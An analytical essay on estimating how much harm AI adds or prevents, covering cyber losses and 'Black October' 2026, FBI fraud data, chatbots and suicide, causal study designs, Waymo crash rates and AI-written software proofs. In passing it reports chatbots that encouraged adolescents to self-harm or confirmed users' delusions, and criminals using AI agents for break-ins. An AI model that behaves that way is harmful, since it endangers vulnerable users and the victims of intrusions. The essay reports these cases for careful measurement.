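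Anthropic can see only the misuse it catches on its own models. It also has commercial reasons to publish the study, since it sells AI to defenders and benefits from a reputation for vigilance, but a company gains little from announcing that criminals find its product useful. The study is good evidence that more ambitious misuse occurs, but weak evidence about how fast it is growing worldwide.

### What insurers paid

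Insurers can see when an attack has led to financial losses. Resilience (2026), which sells cyber insurance to large and medium-sized businesses, reported no losses in the first half of 2026 from AI-specific types of attack, such as tricking an AI system with hidden instructions, attacking the model itself, or misusing AI agents.

The absence of AI-specific losses shows that new kinds of attack hadn't yet cost Resilience's customers money, but not how much AI had contributed to familiar ones. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email and an employee sends him money, the loss belongs under fraud or phishing, not AI. Resilience itself says that AI is already adding to losses by making familiar attacks more effective.

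Attacks that exploited human error, such as phishing and payment fraud, caused 85.3% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2026, up from 17.7% in the same period of 2024. That share can rise without AI-written emails causing more fraud, because it also grows when other losses shrink. Losses that began with a failure at a supplier fell from 33.5% of the total in the first half of 2025 to 2.3% a year later. If a company loses $40 million through suppliers and $60 million through human error one year, and only the second loss recurs the next, the share from human error rises from 60% to 100% even though the amount lost to it hasn't changed.

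Shares of insurance losses also swing because a few claims make up most of the total. Ransomware made up only 5.8% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 but 73% of its losses. The average ransomware claim therefore cost about 44 times as much as the average of all other claims. If an insurer had 60 ransomware claims in one half-year, it would need about 84 in the next, a 40% rise, for the difference to be statistically significant. Claim sizes also vary, so the insurer would need an even larger rise to be sure that its losses had increased.

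An insurer's customers aren't typical either. Insurers may refuse companies with poor security. The share of Resilience's customers with backups that attackers can't alter also rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year. If uninsured companies didn't improve as much, they may have suffered more from attacks even though Resilience's customers did not. Resilience also sells advice on reducing risk, and its announcement recommends the kind of controls it helps customers put in place.

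Its figures end in June 2026, so they can't confirm or contradict a rise that began in late summer, or show what happened in October.

### Black October

Security specialists began calling October 2026 "Black October" before the month was over. The news that month included both attacks and discoveries of flaws, and some of the attacks had happened months earlier. The table separates them. The first four events come from the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, the fifth from The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*, and the last from Wilson (2026), *What happened in Black October?*.

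| Event | Attack or disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites | Disclosure, then attempted attacks | Researchers using AI found the flaws, and a repair came out on 21 October |
| Microsoft's largest software update | Disclosure | Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Attack | A criminal used AI agents, Reuters reported on 19 October |
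| Failure of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets | Attack | Nobody has publicly confirmed whether the attackers used AI |
| Tampering with a backup program's update servers | Attack, from April to July | Researchers described it, and people discussed it as part of October's wave |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Attack | Thieves took about $6.3 billion, and many people blame a North Korean group |

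The PHP flaws caused the most alarm, but they are the hardest to classify. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit them after the announcement. A few automated programs can make millions of attempts, and attempts against repaired websites fail, so this number doesn't measure how many victims there were. Some governments took their websites offline as a precaution. The public loses the use of those websites even if no attacker gets in, and a count of successful attacks would leave out that loss.

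The best evidence that attacks themselves increased is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies, published in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026). Seven of the security firms compared their incident counts with those from October 2025.

| Firm | Change in incidents since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled |
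| Kroll | Up 72% |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat |
| Huntress | Flat |

The median increase is 41%. Three other firms reported increases of around two-thirds over October 2025 or another comparable period, and Cisco handled more than twice its average for 2026.

Some of the larger figures in the survey are counts of requests for help. GuidePoint Security's regular customers called for its response teams five times as often, and Wiz, a security company that Google owns, received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Requests can rise much faster than attacks. Suppose 100 victims each call one firm in a normal month. In a busy month there are 130 victims, but the first firm turns each of them away and each has to call a second. The firms receive 260 calls, an increase of 160%, from only 30% more victims.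 Frightened companies may also ask for an investigation when nothing has happened.

When firms are short of staff, they take on and complete fewer cases, so the number of cases they take on may understate the number of attacks. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

October also got its name before anyone made a careful comparison, and picking the worst month after the fact exaggerates a change. If a firm handles an average of 20 independent incidents a month and nothing changes all year, its busiest month will typically have about 27. Chance could easily explain a peak at one firm, but several firms in different countries peaked at the same time. A few large campaigns could have caused the shared peak without a lasting change in risk. Figures for the following months would help show whether the level stayed high.

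The firms that answered Reuters sell help responding to attacks, and news of a shortage lets them charge more. The two that reported no increase are more credible because they had the same reason to report one. Sophos's staff did bill 23% more hours, however, which suggests that its cases took more work. Rapid7's vice-president, Christiaan Beek, said that minor intrusions had jumped but the number of severe incidents had stayed level.

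### How far the risk moved

Companies disclosed about twice as many flaws per month by August 2026 as in January, a change that hardly needs a statistical test. Attackers probably also exploited more high-risk flaws than in 2025, but the increase in all exploited flaws could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds, depending on who counts them. By October, an ordinary company's chance of needing help after an intrusion was very likely higher than a year earlier.

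It is much less certain whether total harm rose, because the increase may be mainly in incidents that cause small losses. For example, total incidents could rise by 41%, as at Rapid7, while severe incidents don't rise at all. If severe incidents initially made up 5.8% of cases and 73% of losses, the shares that Resilience reported for ransomware, total losses would rise by only about 12%. An insurer could easily miss a rise that small among the usual swings in its losses. If severe incidents also rose by 41%, total losses would rise by 41%.

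The $6.3 billion Binance theft is by far the largest known loss from October. It equals about 1.3% of Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of the annual global cost of cybercrime, a total so uncertain that even the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history would not be detectable in it. The theft shows how severe a single attack can be, but one theft can't establish a trend. In November, Wilson still judged that the scale of damage hackers can inflict had not changed radically.

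The most useful next figures for an insurer or a government would be losses per policy in the last quarter of 2026, for the same customers on the same terms as a year earlier. A fixed group of incident response firms could also report how many severe incidents they handled, using one definition and removing duplicates. If both figures rose and stayed high into 2027, that would be strong evidence of a real increase in harm. If only minor incidents rose, companies would still need more people to handle them, but it would seem too early to talk of a catastrophe.

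## Separating AI from other causes

Even if severe cyberattacks stay at a higher level into 2027, AI may not be the reason. Wars, recessions, new criminal gangs and careless software makers can push the same figures up. An analyst who wants to isolate AI's part needs the attributable share, the part of a harm that would not have occurred without AI:

attributable share = (rate with AI − rate without AI) ÷ rate with AI

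Google counted 10.6 exploited software flaws a month in 2025 and 17.6 a month in the first eight months of 2026. If AI progress was the only thing that changed, it accounts for (17.6 − 10.6) ÷ 17.6, or 40%, of the 2026 figure. But other things may have changed too, and the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about them.

| Assumption about 2026 without AI's progress | Flaws exploited per month | Attributable share |
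|---|---|---|
| Better defences would have lowered the rate | 9.0 | 49% |
| The rate would have stayed as it was in 2025 | 10.6 | 40% |
| The rate would have grown 15%, as VulnCheck's separate count did from 2024 to 2025 | 12.2 | 31% |
| Most of the rise had already happened by late 2025 | 15.0 | 15% |

Google's records contain the 17.6 but not what the rate would have been without AI, so they can't show which row is right. Criminals already had AI in 2025, so even the 40% covers only the effect of AI's progress since then. Chance widens the range further. The rate rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.1 (the 95% confidence interval if the events are independent), so the share could be anywhere from 23% to 52% even if nothing else had changed.

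### Fraud complaints that mention AI

Fraud victims sometimes know or believe that AI was involved. In 2025, the FBI began labeling complaints that mention AI. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of that year's complaints, out of about a million, carried the label. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

| Crime | All reported losses | Losses labelled as AI-related | Share |
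|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fraudulent business emails | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Reported losses rose by $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. AI explains about a fifth of that rise if none of the $893 million in losses labeled as AI-related would have happened without AI, and if there was no AI-related fraud in 2024. The FBI has no AI figure for 2024, so nobody can check the second condition. If AI-related fraud had already caused $500 million in losses in 2024, it grew by only $393 million and explains 9% of the rise.

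PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts applied the label only when the victim mentioned AI, so it misses fraud in which the victim couldn't detect the AI. Someone who exchanges messages with a scammer for weeks can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them. The low figure for business emails therefore looks suspicious, because plausible emails are among the easiest things to write with a chatbot. Ransomware victims see only locked files, which hold no obvious clue to who or what wrote the malicious software.

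About 7% of the money lost to investment fraud was labelled as involving AI. The FBI takes this small share as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That is likely, but the share alone doesn't prove it, because it would be just as small if the other 93% had gone to fraudsters who used no AI.

The label can also cover losses that AI didn't cause, because it applies to any complaint that refers to AI. A complaint about shares in an imaginary AI company could receive it even if the seller used no AI. Even when scammers do use AI, many victims would have lost their money anyway, such as those of a gang that switches from writing its own emails to using a chatbot.

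The two errors can both be large and still leave a total close to the FBI's, because they offset each other. If AI played some part in $6 billion of fraud, that would be nearly seven times the labelled $893 million. But if one in ten of those victims would have escaped without AI, AI added about $600 million in losses, which is less than the labelled total.

An analyst can instead ignore the label and check whether losses departed from their earlier trend. Victims reported losses of $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Losses had already more than doubled by the time ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. From 2020 to 2024 they grew by an average of $3.1 billion a year, and another increase of that size would have brought them to $19.7 billion in 2025, which is $1.2 billion less than victims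 reported. But they also grew by an average of 41% a year, and at that rate they would have reached $23.4 billion, which is $2.5 billion more than victims reported. The analyst could therefore conclude either that something made fraud worse in 2025 or that something held it back, depending on which trend they extended.

People aged 60 and over accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in reported losses since 2024, but only 39% of the losses labelled as AI-related, close to their 37% share of all losses. If AI had driven most of the increase, we would expect their share of the AI-related losses to be much larger. Either something else was raising older people's losses, or they are worse than others at noticing AI.

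### Losses that insurers record under other labels

Insurers have the same trouble with labels. Allianz Commercial, a business insurer, published a report on AI claims in November 2026. AI rose from tenth to second place among businesses' worries in the company's yearly survey, but it would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in the company's claims data, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026).

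Much of the gap comes from record-keeping. Hinton (2026) explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that claims involving AI usually go into older categories such as cyber insurance, product liability and cover for company directors. Most insurers have no system for tracking AI's role. Employees also use AI tools without telling anyone, so an investigator may find no record of that use. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of cases in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

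Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types. The first two columns of the table follow Hinton's account. The last column gives one possible answer to the question that an attributable share depends on.

| Type of loss | Example | What might have happened without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused the harm directly | A truck's driver-assist system allegedly missed a vehicle in its blind spot | The driver might have missed it too |
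| AI was a major factor in a wider dispute | Shareholders sue a company for exaggerating its use of AI | The company might have exaggerated something else |
| AI helped a criminal | A faked video call cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million in 2024 | The gang might have tried a forged email |
| Dependence on AI made another failure worse | A retailer lost the platform on which it ran AI for forecasting and stock control | The platform would still have failed, but recovery might have been cheaper |

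The outage forced the retailer's warehouses to go back to paper, and staff picked the wrong products. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, judged that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. He may be right about the size of the loss, but that doesn't make AI the only cause. If the outage would have cost $1 million without the dependence and cost $5 million with it, AI's attributable share is 80%, while the outage's share is 100% because there would have been no loss without it. Shares can add up to more than 100% when causes work together, so an insurer that knows AI's share is 80% can't conclude that other causes account for only 20%.

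Daum calls the confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance against such losses, so this claim warrants some caution, although the company also volunteered that AI is absent from its own top 20. More importantly, even if every loss involving AI were labeled correctly, the labels would not show how many of those losses would have happened without it.

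### Chatbots and suicide

Coincidence becomes a serious problem when a harm is fairly common and much of the world uses the product. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots and their suicide rate is the same, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week, even if chatbots affect nobody's risk. Many will have used a chatbot in their last days, and some will have told it how they felt.

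Such cases therefore can't show by themselves that chatbots raise the suicide rate, but the small number of known cases doesn't rule it out. If chatbots raised the rate among their users by 1%, 900 more people would die each year, which is too small an increase to notice in a total of 90,000.

Most published evidence on chatbots and mental health consists of individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who said chatbots had harmed their mental health or that of a relative, friend or partner. They often described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to confirm, and common consequences included isolation, hospital admission and job loss. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. A review of press reports, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found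 at least three suicides or attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. The 185 accounts came from people who volunteered them, and neither collection has a comparison group.

Surveys reach people who never contacted a researcher or a journalist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. A chatbot that does this is a dangerous product whether or not the user acts on it. But the figure doesn't show how many of these adolescents harmed themselves, or how many others a chatbot talked out of it.

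#### Who uses chatbots for support

Comparing chatbot users with non-users is hard because people in distress have more reason to seek support from a chatbot. Four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care, AJMC reports, and chatbots have quickly become a substitute.

Differences between the people who use chatbots and those who don't can greatly distort a comparison. Suppose severe depression multiplies the risk of suicide by 20, and 10% of people who confide in chatbots have it, against 5% of everyone else. The suicide rate will be 49% higher among those who confide in chatbots than among everyone else, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. It is also possible to mistake which problem came first. The review of adolescents' mental health cites a large study that followed people over time, in which depression and anxiety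 predicted later dependence on AI.

#### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

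These figures count people in distress who talk to ChatGPT, whether or not it caused their distress. They are also uncertain, because when a condition is this rare, many of the users a detector flags are false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users showed these signs, and the detector caught four-fifths of them but also wrongly flagged 0.11% of all users. It would report 0.15%, and nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that later figures may not be comparable, so a rise to 0.20% could come from a change in the detector.

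OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory ChatGPT responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The company defined "unsatisfactory" itself, with help from clinicians, who agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the responses they rated. The result is encouraging, but it describes only what ChatGPT wrote, and the company has given no figure for what happened to the users.

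#### Studies of depression

A survey study led by Roy Perlis and published in January 2026 linked AI use to depressive symptoms among American adults (Harvard Kennedy School, *How is AI use connected with depression?*). The link remained after the researchers accounted for social media use, but they cautioned that the findings were "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI (The South First, *Using AI every day*).

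*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* handles the order of events better because it measures depression again after recording AI use. It uses survey data to imitate a randomised trial, weighting the answers to make people who used AI several times a week comparable with everyone else. At the later measurement, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The difference is not statistically significant, and the interval makes a large average worsening unlikely.

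But only 16.3% of the 19,099 original participants answered the later survey. If the people AI had hurt most were the least likely to reply, the study would have missed them. Rare harm would also barely change the average. If AI raised the score of one user in 1,000 by 15 points, enough to turn a healthy person into a severely depressed one, the average would rise by 0.015 points. And among the 3,109 people who replied, one would expect 0.3 suicides a year, so the study is too small to provide useful evidence about suicide.

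The harm from chatbots may well fall on a small group. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. The paper also mentions users who report fewer suicidal thoughts. If chatbots cause some deaths and prevent others, case reports will mostly describe the deaths they caused.

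#### What would show an effect on suicide

The most direct evidence would be a higher suicide rate among AI users than among otherwise similar people. Researchers would have to follow almost 5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in a rate of 9 per 100,000. They could do this only if health authorities and AI companies combined their records.

A smaller study could match each user in crisis who died with a similar user in crisis who survived, then compare how many in each group the chatbot had encouraged to self-harm. If it had done so for 20 of 100 people who died and 10 of 100 who survived, the odds of having received such encouragement would be 2.25 times as high among those who died. This would be much stronger evidence than any number of unmatched cases. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because people in the deepest distress may have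 longer conversations, which give a chatbot more chances to encourage self-harm.

### Designs that separate causes

Researchers have a few study designs for estimating how often a harm would have occurred without AI. Each uses something observable as a stand-in for the world without AI and depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

| Design | What stands in for the world without AI | What has to be true | A possible use |
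|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People whom chance left without the AI | Few people drop out or switch groups | Giving a safer chatbot to a random half of users first |
| Exposed and unexposed groups, before and after | The change in a group that AI didn't reach | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Comparing frauds that AI helps with frauds it doesn't |
| Sudden change | The level just before a model's release | Nothing else changed at the same time | Counting attacks in the weeks around a release |
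| Dose and response | Places or people with little AI use | They don't differ from heavy users in other ways | Comparing regions where use grew quickly and slowly |
| Tracing a single case | An investigator's judgement of what would have happened | The evidence survives, and the judgement is sound | Reading the records of an attack or a conversation |

#### Randomised trials

A randomised trial, like the one in the biology laboratory, is the most convincing design because no hidden factor, such as depression, can decide who gets the AI. Nobody can hand AI to a random half of the world's criminals, but a company can experiment on its own product. Companies often release updates gradually, and if chance decides which users go first, a gradual release becomes a trial at little extra cost. OpenAI's 2025 update would have been a good candidate. Researchers could have compared how many users in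 each half later needed emergency care, which is more common than suicide. (It would be wrong to withhold a version known to be safer for long, so such a trial has to be short.)

Trials can find benefits too. The South First mentions one in which using a chatbot helped participants.

#### Exposed and unexposed groups

Without random assignment, researchers can compare changes in similar harms with and without AI. For example, if fraud that relies on AI grows by 50% while similar fraud without AI grows by 30%, they attribute the extra 20 percentage points to AI.

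The FBI's figures for people aged 60 and over allow a rough comparison between types of fraud with higher and lower shares of AI-labelled losses. The share was 7% for investment fraud and less than 1% for credit card and cheque fraud. From 2024 to 2025, losses to investment fraud rose by 92%, while losses to card and cheque fraud rose by 113%. Taken at face value, this would suggest that AI slowed the growth in fraud losses.

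This comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI. From 2023 to 2024, losses to investment fraud rose by 48% while losses to card and cheque fraud fell by 11%, so there is no reason to think the two would have moved together in 2025 without AI. Researchers should always check earlier years before relying on a comparison like this. A better one would use two groups that had tracked each other for several years, such as the same scam in two languages, only one of which AI had recently become able to write well.

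#### Sudden changes

A break in a long, steady series is good evidence that something happened. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports figures from the company Beazley Security. The number of newly disclosed software flaws had historically changed by no more than 10% from one quarter to the next, but it rose by 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 36% in the second. Even if disclosures would have grown by 10% in both quarters anyway, about 25% of the second-quarter total is more than the old pattern would explain. Beazley attributes the rise to AI agents, which is credible because software makers have described using AI to find the flaws.

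The case is weaker for attacks. Exploited flaws in the US government's catalogue rose by only 10% in the second quarter, and Beazley found that attackers' ways of getting in had changed little. (The Business Times, which reported no rise in the catalogue by late July, may have compared different periods.)

Zero-days look more like a break from earlier years. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 60 to 100 a year over the four years before 2025. If the pace of the first eight months of 2026 continued, the year would end with 132, though an exceptionally high count in August accounts for much of the excess.

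Several companies now release new models within weeks of one another, so a jump in harm will usually follow some release, even if the release didn't cause it. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation for dates without a release. If half of those dates show jumps just as large, the jump after the release is weak evidence that the release caused it. Criminals also take time to adopt new tools, so a release may increase harm gradually, and looking for jumps can't distinguish that increase from an ordinary trend.

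#### Dose and response

If AI causes a harm, more AI should usually bring more of that harm. A study of American suicide rates used the same reasoning to test a protective measure. In July 2022 the United States introduced 988, a short number for a crisis hotline. Deaths by suicide among young adults later fell, but that fall alone could have had many causes. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that the researchers also found the greatest decreases in suicide in the states where use of the hotline grew most.

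Even so, the magazine warns that the hotline may not explain the whole drop, because the states that promoted it most may have improved other mental health services at the same time. A similar study of chatbots would compare suicide trends in places where use grew quickly and slowly. Depressed people seek out chatbots, but comparing places would avoid much of this problem because depression is less likely to drive a whole state's use of AI. The study would still need companies to publish how many people use their products in each place, and it would miss any effect that was similar everywhere.

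#### Tracing a single case

Investigators can sometimes trace AI's role step by step, as Google did with the exploit it found in May 2026. A case reported by Help Net Security shows the value and limits of this work. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its public announcement, and five more were using it within seven. They stole data and installed malware.

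The sequence of events is clear, but the share of the harm attributable to AI could be almost anything. If nobody would have found the flaw for years without the AI agent, none of these break-ins would have happened when they did, and the share is 100%. If criminals would have found it a month later and kept it secret, more companies might have lost data, in which case the AI agent reduced the harm. Tracing must therefore be combined with the other designs to show how much harm AI adds.

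### What epidemiology and climate science offer

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with tobacco. They couldn't randomly assign people to smoke, so the industry could always suggest that some hidden trait led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before calling a link causal: how strong it is, how consistent it is across studies, how specific it is, whether the cause came first, whether a larger dose brings more harm, whether there is a plausible mechanism, whether the link fits what else is known, whether experiments support it, and whether similar causes have similar effects. He didn't intend them as a checklist, and he warned that none of them could settle the question alone.

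The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was convincing largely because the link was so strong. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers, which gives an attributable share of 90% among smokers. A hidden trait would need an extremely strong effect to produce a tenfold difference. But in the example of people who confide in chatbots, a modest difference in who used them was enough to produce a 49% higher suicide rate. AI's effects on common harms are likely to be small in percentage terms, so other causes could easily produce differences of the same size.

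By Bradford Hill's standards for judging causation, the evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions is fairly good on mechanism, because transcripts can show a chatbot agreeing with a false belief. It is poor on timing, because many users were ill before they started using chatbots. No one has estimated how strongly chatbot use is linked to suicide. The evidence that AI has increased the discovery of software flaws meets the standards much better. The rise is large, it followed the arrival of capable tools, and the people finding the flaws explain how they did it.

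Climate scientists face a problem closer to the AI one, because they also have only one world to observe. After a heatwave, they run models of the atmosphere many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without human emissions. If the heatwave occurs in 2% of the simulated years with the emissions and 1% of those without, the attributable share is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 50%. In 2004, scientists at the Met Office and Oxford estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003.

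Climate scientists estimate how much more likely emissions have made a type of heatwave, without claiming that emissions caused any particular one. Someone investigating the Arup fraud could likewise ask how much more often such frauds succeed with a faked video than without one. Investigators could measure that difference even though they can't know what this particular gang would have done without the faked video.

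The comparison with these older sciences fails in three ways. First, AI reaches almost everyone at once. Tobacco researchers could find people who had never smoked, but people who have never opened a chatbot still receive emails that criminals wrote with one, and their bank's AI may block their payments. If AI raised fraud against users and non-users by the same 20%, comparing the two groups would show no effect.

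Attackers adapt, so comparing a crime that AI affects with one it doesn't can overstate the harm from AI. Suppose phone fraud and cheque fraud each cost $100 million. AI then makes phone fraud more profitable and some gangs switch to it from cheque fraud, so phone fraud losses rise to $150 million and cheque fraud losses fall to $70 million. A researcher who uses cheque fraud as the unexposed group will add the $50 million rise to the $30 million fall and conclude that AI added $80 million in losses, although total losses rose by only $20 million.

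Climate models are based on physical laws that hold with or without greenhouse gas emissions, and scientists can test the models against past weather. No such law describes how many people would take up fraud in a world without chatbots. The expected-harm formula can give an estimate for that world, but its inputs are largely experts' guesses, so the share of harm attributed to AI is uncertain too.

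Companies could release a new chatbot in some countries a month before others, in random order. People in the later countries would then serve as a comparison group for that month. This would work for measuring harms to the chatbot's own users, such as dependence or delusions. It would help little with measuring effects on cybercrime, because a criminal in a country that has the chatbot can attack a hospital in one that doesn't.

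## Weighing new dangers against new protections

By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo had had about 180 crashes that injured somebody. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. If that is right, the taxis prevented about 840 crashes. An analyst who counted only the 180 that happened, which an incident database could list as harm involving AI, would then wrongly conclude that the taxis had made the roads more dangerous.

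Harm that AI prevents goes unrecorded, since nobody reports a crash that didn't happen and few people learn that their bank's software stopped a fraudulent payment. Analysts have to estimate it the same way they estimate the harm AI causes, by working out what would have happened without AI. The overall effect is the harm AI adds minus the harm it prevents, and leaving out either can make a net decrease in harm look like an increase, or the reverse.

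### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and around San Francisco. The company took its crash numbers from the reports it must file with the American road-safety regulator. It took the numbers for human drivers from police records in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave most weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

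| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Chance explains very little of the gap. With about 180 injury crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%.

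The comparison group matters more. It includes everybody who drives in those areas, even people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. That suits a government that wants to know how Waymo's taxis change current safety. A city choosing between Waymo and professional taxi drivers would need the taxi drivers' crash rate, and Waymo has found no public data on it. Even if taxi drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

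Waymo raised the injury rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that the regulator estimates go unreported to police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction would be about 74%. The comparison should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so dividing crashes by miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

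Waymo has a financial interest in a good result, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, but a higher rate than theirs in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both can be right, because the institute also counted minor crashes and its data end in 2024.

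Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect only about three deaths if average drivers covered the same distance as Waymo. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow.

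Finally, the estimate of 840 prevented crashes assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile driven by a human. If half of those miles replaced no driving, because the passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, the taxis prevented only about 330 injury crashes. If less than 18% of the miles replaced human driving, the taxis increased the total number of injury crashes.

### Proofs that software can't crash

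Waymo can compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. For software, some of the strongest evidence of a new protection is mathematical and doesn't measure how many attacks the protection stopped.

Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't cover every input, because even a ten-byte file has more than 10²⁴ possible values, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need about 38 billion years. A formal proof covers every possible input at once, as a theorem about triangles covers every triangle. But Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs have historically taken experts years, so few software projects could use them.

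Anthropic and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs build on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method. The team turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, verified Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also repaired flaws it found.

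The guarantee applies to a model of a computer in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and phones use other processors, which run different compiled code, so the proofs don't carry over automatically. The libraries may also have flaws that these tests never reach. Claude failed to prove some of its targets, so the 239 successes are not a success rate.

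Proving more than that software won't crash is harder, because someone must first define exactly how it should behave. Metz warns in *Cyber Defence* that even then, people may use the software in ways its designers didn't foresee, and hackers may still get in.

Nobody has estimated how much harm the proofs prevent. Google saw attackers use one in every 431 flaws disclosed in 2026, so removing 1,000 ordinary flaws might stop attackers from exploiting two or three. The benefit could be larger because many programs share these libraries, or smaller if attackers switch to other flaws.

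### The race to repair

A tool that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too, and AI finds serious ones. Half of the flaws that AI probably discovered let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, against 26% of other flaws, Help Net Security reports from Google's study. (Google puts the generally higher risk of AI-found flaws largely down to where researchers point their tools.)

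Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a hidden flaw. If defenders never look for it, there is a 10% chance that criminals will find it and break into 500 hospitals, an average of 50 break-ins. Now suppose an AI tool finds the flaw and the program's maker publishes a repair. Criminals also read the announcement, and there is a 20% chance that they attack hospitals that haven't installed the repair. If they get into 100 hospitals, the average is 20 break-ins, and the discovery has made hospitals safer. If hospitals install the repair more slowly and criminals get into 300, the average is 60, and hospitals would have been better off if nobody had looked for the flaw.

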